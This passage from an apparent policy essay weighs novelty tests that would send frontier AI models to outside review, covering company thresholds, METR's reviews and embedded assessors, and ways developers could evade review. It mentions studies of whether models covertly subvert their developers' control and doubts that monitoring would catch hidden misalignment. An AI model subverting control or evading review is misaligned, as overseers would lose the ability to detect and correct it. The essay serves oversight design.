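The argument for writing such a definition anyway is that the next company may judge differently, but one is hard to write because attack and defence both keep changing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice, and that finding a flaw is equally useful for exploiting it and for fixing it. If the threshold were 50 serious flaws found per week, for example, reaching it might be alarming in April but ordinary by the following spring, once software companies were running similar models on their own code.

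OpenAI did have a written cyber threshold when it faced a similar decision four months later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI thus acted without proof that Astra had these capabilities, though only on a harm it had already listed. The written threshold also let outsiders hold the company to its commitment, since anyone could look up what the critical level meant.

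Anthropic has since made another such broad decision without a threshold. Its policy allows it to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if no rule requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up with development.

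### A threshold that Anthropic met on a forecast

Even a carefully written danger threshold can be hard to apply, as the automated-research threshold shows. Anthropic would meet it with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubled, as long as automation plausibly caused the doubling in large part and the doubling was likely to lead to further acceleration.

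In the policy's example of this doubling, the gains from more computing power and better methods multiply to make training nine times as effective in a normal year. At twice that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

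In July Anthropic revised the definition because it did not clearly cover one case. AI might greatly speed up research while other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slowed. Overall progress would then look steady. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which it meant to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement. Anthropic acknowledged in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

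Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean progress of about 76 times in a year instead of 81, which is practically the same given the uncertainty in any such estimate. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

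On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's direction and the documentation a single model. He also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

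Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration may learn of it months late. But the firm requirement for external review applies to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, it is unclear from the policy whether a review is due. A novelty trigger would avoid this problem because it would compare each new model with those already assessed, without estimating the whole company's pace.

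### What METR has found

In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and in May it published one of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). In both cases METR reviewed an original text and then a revised one, and it expected Anthropic to update the public versions to match the revisions. External reviewers can change what a developer tells the public about a model even if they have no power to block it.

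The most critical review concerned misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. However, they relied mainly on the first claim, judging that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

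They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An assurance based on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds when those capabilities grow. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A later model that was much better at covert action would remove the main reason for METR's agreement, even if Anthropic's safeguards had not changed. A rule requiring a new outside review after such a jump would fit METR's reasoning better than a fixed schedule.

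For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not alter the conclusions.

For the November work on automated research, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. METR could still share its overall conclusions freely and describe the redacted material in general terms. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning about the risk on trust.

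### Assessors inside the companies

Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff have company hardware and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses, though it can require narrow redactions.

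OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

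Two of the assessors have described their assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control of them or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect such plans in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce is to judge how well those tests capture what the models do, which helps anyone who later relies on the results.

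| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks and its analysis of them | Attempts by models to subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

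Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers who know what the assessors were not allowed to see can judge whether a report of no problems rests on a complete search.

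These arrangements came from public pledges and, in OpenAI's account, from the White House accord, and none depends on a threshold or on a model's novelty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. Permanent assessors could look into a new capability when staff first notice it, but in pilots lasting six weeks or four months, assessors would be present at that moment only by chance. If OpenAI trained its own version of Alder 3 a month after Apollo's team had left, OpenAI's framework would let it decide whether to ask anyone back.

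## How to tell that a capability falls outside existing standards

A rule that takes that decision away from the developer needs a test of novelty that gives the same result for the same model, whoever applies it. The table lists five candidates. A test "fires" when its result triggers an outside review of the model.

| Test | Inputs | Fires when | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
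| Margin | Scores of the new model and the best assessed model on the same benchmark | The new score is higher by more than a set margin | Chance, or better tools for the new model | Abilities that no benchmark covers |
| Trend | Past record scores and their dates | The score is well above the forecast for its date | A forecast based on an unusually slow period | Dangerous abilities that arrive on schedule |
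| Saturation | A score with its error range, and a level of concern | The benchmark cannot show that the model is below that level | Strong but harmless models | Abilities for which nobody has set a level |
| Coverage | A description of what the model did, and a list of standards and threat scenarios | A potentially harmful ability matches nothing on the list | Trivial variations on familiar abilities | Abilities that fit a vague entry, or that nobody noticed |
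| Compute | Operations used in training | The total is a set multiple of the largest assessed run | Inefficient training | Better methods, and gains made after training |

### The margin test

The margin test fires when

S_new − S_best > m

where S_new is the new model's score, S_best is the highest score of any assessed model and m is a margin that allows for chance.

Suppose reviewers have assessed the model that found 55 of the 100 planted flaws in the cyber test, and Birch's model then finds 70. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points. With a margin of 11 points, a new model that was only as good as the assessed one would exceed the margin by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Birch's model exceeds it with a lead of 15 points, so it counts as falling outside the existing standards.

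The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of benchmarks. If reviewers run 20 independent benchmarks and accept a 5 per cent risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Real benchmarks overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Cutting the risk on each benchmark to 0.25 per cent brings the total back to about 5 per cent, but it also raises the margin required on the cyber test to 19 points, and Birch's model is no longer flagged. It makes sense to use a few long benchmarks instead of many short ones, because quadrupling the number of tasks in a benchmark halves its standard error.

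Reviewers could also combine many benchmarks into a single scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. That lead would have triggered the test if it required a margin of more than three points, but not if it required more than five. Six days later, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra counted as new would have depended on whether reviewers had finished assessing Fable 5.2.

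An overall score can hide a jump in one field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 overall, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Astra's later overall figure is 169, so comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Lee's 166 would give a lead of eight points instead of five. Reviewers therefore need to take both scores from the same edition of an index.

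### The trend test

The trend test allows for expected progress. It fires when

S_new − (S_0 + g × t) > m

where S_0 is the previous record, g is the usual growth per year and t is the number of years since that record.

Epoch found in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2's five-point lead therefore equaled about four months of growth. OpenAI had not yet released Astra on 7 August, so at most three months separated the two releases, and the expected gain was no more than 3.6 points. Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend by at least 1.4 points. If progress had already doubled to 28 points a year, however, the expected gain over three months would have been about seven points, and Fable 5.2 would have been behind the trend.

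The other well-known series is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, based on how long human experts took to complete software tasks. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at about 27 hours.

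Because horizons grow by doubling, the trend test compares ratios instead of differences:

log2(H_new / H_0) − t / d > m

H_new and H_0 are the new and previous record horizons, t is the time between them and d is the doubling time. The first term is the number of doublings that happened, and the second is the number the trend predicted.

A margin test that fired at every doubling would fire about three times a year (12 / 3.6 = 3.3), while a trend test might never fire. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in a year, from tasks that take an expert 27 hours to tasks that take about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. No model would have beaten the forecast. The main weakness of the trend test as a safety rule is that it would miss a dangerous capability that was expected.

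Forecasts can also be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why her forecast looked too low by March. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had reached about 12 hours, whereas the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied six to seven hours. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the central estimate would have triggered the test but the lower bound would not.

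METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every model's horizon equally has little effect on comparisons between models. It matters much more for a fixed limit, such as "no unreviewed model above 40 hours".

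Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of progress is a trend test applied to the growth rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's study of Anthropic as showing that the company had already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate as about 2 times the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, the low end of which is well short of the threshold. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw the private data could not be sure of the result.

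### The saturation test

A model triggers the saturation test when the upper end of its error range reaches a level that worries reviewers. If that level were a 40-hour horizon, Opus 4.6 would have triggered the test in March because its range extended to 66 hours, even though its central estimate was 12.

A developer may not be able to rule out a capability even if its model repeatedly fails a benchmark. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous laboratory task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row.

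Several findings suggest that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In March, METR (2026) described its set of about 230 tasks as approaching saturation, with none longer than 30 hours and estimates often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. When the analyst instead altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, because the extra successes changed the slope of the fitted curve. A margin test that relied on the estimate could therefore miss a model because it had improved on short tasks.

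Longer tasks help, but timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current doubling time, the best models might be close to solving those tasks too by the time the results were ready.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to assess. Kinniment's team also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Grading such work takes experts' time and depends on their opinions, so reviewers cannot simply run hundreds of attempts to narrow the error range.

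A record score may also exaggerate what a model can do in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the top two models on Epoch's index both fell short of Epoch's standard for its own employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the measured ones. The comparison combines different kinds of task, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap that large suggests that some novelty alarms would be set off by abilities that models show mainly in tests.

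### The coverage test

In the coverage test, reviewers list what the model has done in testing and internal use, then look for a standard or an agreed threat scenario that covers each ability. The test does not require a score. If an ability could plausibly lead to serious harm and no standard or scenario covers it, it goes to outside review. The European code similarly requires developers to look for materially different ways in which a model could cause harm.

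The result depends on how the list is worded. An entry for "chemistry" covers Alder 3, so the test is not triggered. If the entry is "chemistry with a person approving each step", nine days of unattended work falls outside it. An entry such as "chemistry for up to 48 hours on dyes and solvents" would be too narrow, because a two-day run with an adhesive would count as new. Describing each ability by its field, how long the model works alone and what equipment or accounts it controls is a practical compromise. Two reviewers could classify the abilities separately and, if they disagree about one, treat it as having no match on the list.

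Of the five tests, only this one could detect an ability before anyone has written a benchmark for it. It also depends more than the others on people noticing what the model can do. If Alder's staff had given the model only written exams, the laboratory ability would not have been on the list.

### The compute test

The compute test fires when

C_new / C_best ≥ k

where C_new is the new model's training compute, C_best is that of the largest assessed model and k is a multiple such as four. Its great advantage is timing. A developer knows the planned figure before training starts, so assessors can prepare while the model is still learning.

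A count of raw operations leaves out improvements in training methods. Suppose more computing power and better methods each triple the effectiveness of training every year, which together would give the ninefold gain in Anthropic's example. A threshold set at a fourfold increase in raw operations would be reached about every 15 months. The same threshold for effective compute, which counts both kinds of gain, would be reached about every seven and a half months. Effective compute is the better measure of progress, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's estimate of how much its methods had improved.

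### How elicitation changes the result

All the tests except the compute test depend on how well evaluators draw out a model's abilities. Suppose Alder 2 scored 40 with poor tools and Alder 3 scores 60 with good ones. The 20-point lead exceeds a margin of 11. But when evaluators retest Alder 2 with the good tools, it scores 52, so the lead shrinks to eight and the test is no longer met. Evaluators can also underestimate a new model's lead, because a model they have had for three days may look no better than an old one they have spent a year learning to use.

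Better elicitation can also make the compute test obsolete. The UK AI Security Institute cited gains equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. For Alder 3, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, that would be equivalent to using between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26. In effect, the model would cross the American threshold of 10^26 without further training.

Evaluators should test the new model and the reference model with the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. That is not always possible. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A regulator that wanted to keep using the same reference model for several years would have to make sure somebody preserved a working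 copy.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The margin and trend tests give less warning when abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

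A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer shows no improvement as a model goes from getting one digit out of five right to getting four. When scored with partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

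The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an experiment has 50 steps, and a single mistake ruins it.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole experiment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

The ability to carry out a single step improves gradually, but the chance of completing the whole experiment jumps from almost zero to more than half (right-hand column). Reviewers who want warning of that jump should score the steps. The jump still matters for judging harm, because someone who wants to make a toxin needs the whole experiment to work.

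Scoring may not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed no better than guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even on measures that gave partial credit.

Recent work has widened the dispute from single abilities to the scales used to measure them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so claims that a model was a "big leap" have no firm basis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks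 to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model could have seemed to leap ahead simply because it reached the range where tasks were almost equally hard.

Lewis's objection weakens the trend test more than the margin test, because the trend test has to measure how much better a model is, while the margin test mainly has to establish that it is better. Fithian's result is less of a problem for today's horizons of many hours, because the relation between human time and difficulty was close to linear outside the flat region.

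The same uncertainty affects the debate about Anthropic's pace. In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests that METR's published scores fit one substantial jump with the Mythos models followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone but not clearly against this combination. A single jump would trigger a trend test once, but faster growth would keep triggering it until somebody updated the forecast. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It cautioned that progress in other fields might not have sped up similarly, so a trend drawn from coding would be a poor guide to skills such as manipulating people.

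### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A real discovery shows how much the results of the five tests can differ. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so updating a single product would not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose.

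Officials agreed that the discovery was real but described its seriousness differently. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices of 2 December. In one, the NSA alone called the flaws "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

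| Test | Would it have fired? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Yes, if reviewers had been counting new weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and earlier models had found none | At the discovery |
| Trend | Probably not, since a forecast would have needed a series of earlier discoveries | Never, or only because of a general jump in ability |
| Saturation | Yes | Before the discovery |
| Coverage | Yes, if the list separated breaking cryptography from ordinary hacking | When staff began testing for it, or at the discovery |
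| Compute | Unknown, because the companies have not named the models | Before training ended, if at all |

The saturation test would have given the first warning because no benchmark could have shown that a model strong in mathematics was unable to find such a weakness. Cryptographers trust a method after many attempts to break it have failed, and nobody knows in advance how hard an undiscovered attack is. But the test would have given the same warning about earlier models that found nothing, so the warning would not have been very informative.

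The coverage test would have been the most useful if its list was detailed enough. A planted software flaw is a mistake in one program, whereas a weakness in the mathematics can affect every program that uses it. A reviewer who classified both as "cyberattack" would have found an existing standard and sent nobody to investigate. An entry for "cryptographic research" could also have made the new ability look familiar, because Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, a different branch of the subject.

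Nobody outside the companies and the government can say when any of this happened, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. A rule tied to public release would not have triggered a review, since neither company had released the models, so the test would have had to apply during development.

The case also shows a problem with secret baselines. Suppose one company made its discovery in September and the other in October. If the September finding went into a confidential register, the October model would not have been the first with the ability, so a simple novelty trigger would not have applied, even though the model was just as dangerous. If the register left the finding out, the October model would have counted as new, but only because the reviewers' record was incomplete.

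### Which models belong in the baseline

Drafters can keep the baseline up to date in three main ways: by using the best model ever assessed, the best model that has been on the market for at least 12 months, or a fixed list. Epoch's index shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the best score is 174, every leading model gets a full assessment immediately, and scores have risen steadily by 14 points a year. The best model from a year ago would have scored about 160, and a list from two years ago would stop at about 146. With a margin of three points, three new models would fare as follows.

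| Baseline | Model scoring 162 | Model scoring 170 | Model scoring 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ever assessed (174) | No review | No review | Review |
| Best on the market for 12 months (160) | No review | Review | Review |
| Fixed list, two years old (146) | Review | Review | Review |

Using the best model ever assessed as the baseline fits the ordinary meaning of "new" and sends the fewest models to review. Small improvements cannot add up unnoticed as long as only fully assessed models can raise the baseline. But a company can avoid heavier review because a competitor's more capable model was already assessed. The model that scores 170 may come from a company with weak security and few safeguards, and reviewers would not have learned about either by assessing a competitor's model.

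Under the 12-month baseline, a capability counts as new until it has been on the market for a year. That gives incidents time to happen and researchers time to study them, which a test before release cannot do. However, almost every leading model then goes to review, including those that only match their competitors. Time on the market is also weak evidence if few people use the capability or nobody reports accidents.

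A fixed list is the easiest to understand and to defend in court, since a developer can read it and tell whether its model falls outside it. It also goes out of date quickly. Under the same assumptions, the leading models would exceed it by more than three points within three months, and after that the rule would treat every new leading model as unprecedented. A list works better for abilities than for scores, because a description such as "unattended laboratory work for up to two days" still means the same thing after the best models have improved.

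The 12-month baseline is close to the one-year definition of a frontier model that Brundage and colleagues use. Under that definition, a frontier model would currently score about 160 or more on Epoch's index. A model can stop counting as frontier without changing, and so without becoming any safer. A relative definition is therefore reasonable for deciding which developers must run the tests, but poor for deciding that a model no longer needs attention.

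Brundage and colleagues also call for deeper review of companies closer to the state of the art. They recommend their first level of assurance for frontier AI generally and want the leading companies to soon reach the second, which gives auditors more access to non-public information. A novelty trigger could use the same two levels, with the lighter one for models that only match a competitor's model that has already been assessed.

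### A workable combination

No single test is good enough, but four of them can do different jobs in one procedure, with the best model ever assessed as the baseline:

1. **Compute gives notice.** A developer that plans a run with four times the effective compute of the largest assessed model tells assessors in advance. This does not trigger a review by itself.
2. **The margin test covers known hazards.** Evaluators test the new model and the reference model with the same tools on five benchmarks of 400 tasks each. With a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm on each benchmark, the total risk is about 5 per cent, and the margin on a benchmark like Birch's is about eight points.
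3. **The saturation test checks the passes.** If the margin test does not fire, the result counts only when the benchmark could have shown that the model was below the level of concern.
4. **The coverage test looks for everything else.** Outside reviewers compare the abilities seen in testing and internal use with a public list of standards and scenarios.

If a capability triggers any of the last three tests, outsiders review that capability and not the whole model. Officials can use the trend test to decide how often to replace the benchmarks and how many assessors they will need, but it plays no part in judging individual models.

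The procedure gives sensible results for the imaginary companies. If Birch's 15-point lead remains on the longer benchmark, its model goes to review for cyber capabilities. Elm's model goes to review for biology because its score of 98 per cent on a saturated test is uninformative. Alder 3 matches Alder 2 on the written chemistry exam but goes to review for unattended laboratory work. Cedar's model, six months later, does not need that review if the reviewers of Alder 3 have published requirements that it can meet.

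The procedure also needs a separate danger threshold. Otherwise, the second company to find a weakness in the internet's cryptography could escape review because the first had already reported one.

Its weakest point is the coverage test, which relies on somebody noticing an ability and describing it fairly. The developer will usually see the ability first and has a reason to describe it in familiar terms. Reviewers who see only the developer's list cannot tell what is missing, so they would need access to test logs and to some of the staff who use the model every day. In fields such as biology, where good benchmarks are scarce, the saturation test may be triggered by nearly every strong model, which would make outside review routine rather than a response to novelty. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't show that eight points is the right margin on a cyber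 test or that five benchmarks are enough. The margin test is also reliable only if the model performs as well as it can and its developer wants an accurate score.

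## How developers can avoid or exploit the trigger

A developer that expects novelty to lead to weeks of outside review has a reason to make its model look familiar. It can do this by how it describes the model, what it compares the model to, how well it tests it or when it releases it. The best-documented cases involve aircraft and medical devices, because regulators in both fields have used novelty triggers for decades.

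### Describing a new function as an old one

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At steep angles, engine thrust could push the nose up further and risk a stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

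The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2013 Boeing meeting. Employees worried that if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, while still calling it MCAS internally. An entry in Boeing's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

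Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. CBS News reported that a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee's staff accepted that some documents did so, and that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim. Describing it that way could therefore mislead officials even though Boeing had disclosed the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found that disconnected groups at the FAA had received details of MCAS in fragments. It concluded that MCAS should have been treated as a novelty and clearly highlighted to the FAA's technical staff. Officials who knew the details would probably have demanded a formal paper on this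 new use of the stabiliser. Judging in hindsight, the panel believed that this paper, which was never written, would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

A medical manufacturer relabelled its product more openly. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes the Menaflex, a collagen implant that replaces damaged cartilage in the knee. Its maker, ReGen, began a trial to support premarket approval, but the implant showed no benefit on any of the three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied for 510(k) clearance on the grounds that the implant was a surgical mesh, like those surgeons use to repair hernias. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of the comparison meshes went into a weight-bearing joint. The FDA refused two applications and cleared the third in December 2008. Nine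 months later it published a preliminary report criticising its own handling of the case.

Alder could similarly describe Alder 3 as an upgrade to its chemistry assistant. A rule can make this harder by requiring developers to describe what a model does instead of what kind of product it is. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to say that MCAS moves the stabiliser without a pilot's command, using one sensor at a time. One team of reviewers should receive the whole description, along with the developer's internal comparisons of the new model with its predecessor. If Alder's engineers call something a breakthrough in their own documents, reviewers should ask why Alder calls it an upgrade in its application.

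### Advancing in small steps

Predicate creep can take a product far from its starting point even when no single comparison is misleading. Hines and colleagues trace one chain back from a 2008 test that identifies where a cancer began. The test's predicate was 2005 software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

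In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) looked for a quicker way to detect such chains. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, so a change of code along a chain suggests a new use or technology. They traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot to 50 devices with 15 different codes, including laparoscopes, freezing instruments and an operating table. Reviewers should look more closely where the code changes, although a change does not show that a device is unsafe. An AI register could similarly flag any chain of comparisons in which a model gains a new type of tool or works alone for much longer.

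Suppose Alder releases ten models, each scoring 2 per cent higher than the one before. The last scores 22 per cent higher than the original (1.02^10 = 1.22). If a gain of more than 5 per cent triggers a review, the last model triggers one when compared with the original, but not when compared with the model just before it.

| Release | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the original model | Gain over the last model reviewed |
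|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 6%, so review |
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 6%, so review |
| 9 | 2% | 20% | 6%, so review |
| 10 | 2% | 22% | 2% |

A rule that compares each model with the last one reviewed, rather than with the previous release, triggers three reviews instead of none. Any model that goes unreviewed is then at most about 4 per cent ahead of the last one reviewed.

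Measurement error makes the first rule even weaker. If the original model solves 50 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, the first step adds one percentage point. Evaluators who accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need about 13,500 tasks to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The total gain, from 50 to 61 per cent, would show up clearly on 400 tasks.

#### Whether the European code prevents drift

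Appendix 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* seems to use the safer baseline, because newer reference models must have completed the full risk assessment. The appendix leaves unclear whether a model that had no outside evaluation because it resembled an earlier one can itself become a reference model.

The text better supports the stricter reading. If a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the models that relied on it. This implies that those models had not completed the full assessment, so they could not have served as references. The code's recitals also call for interpretation in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

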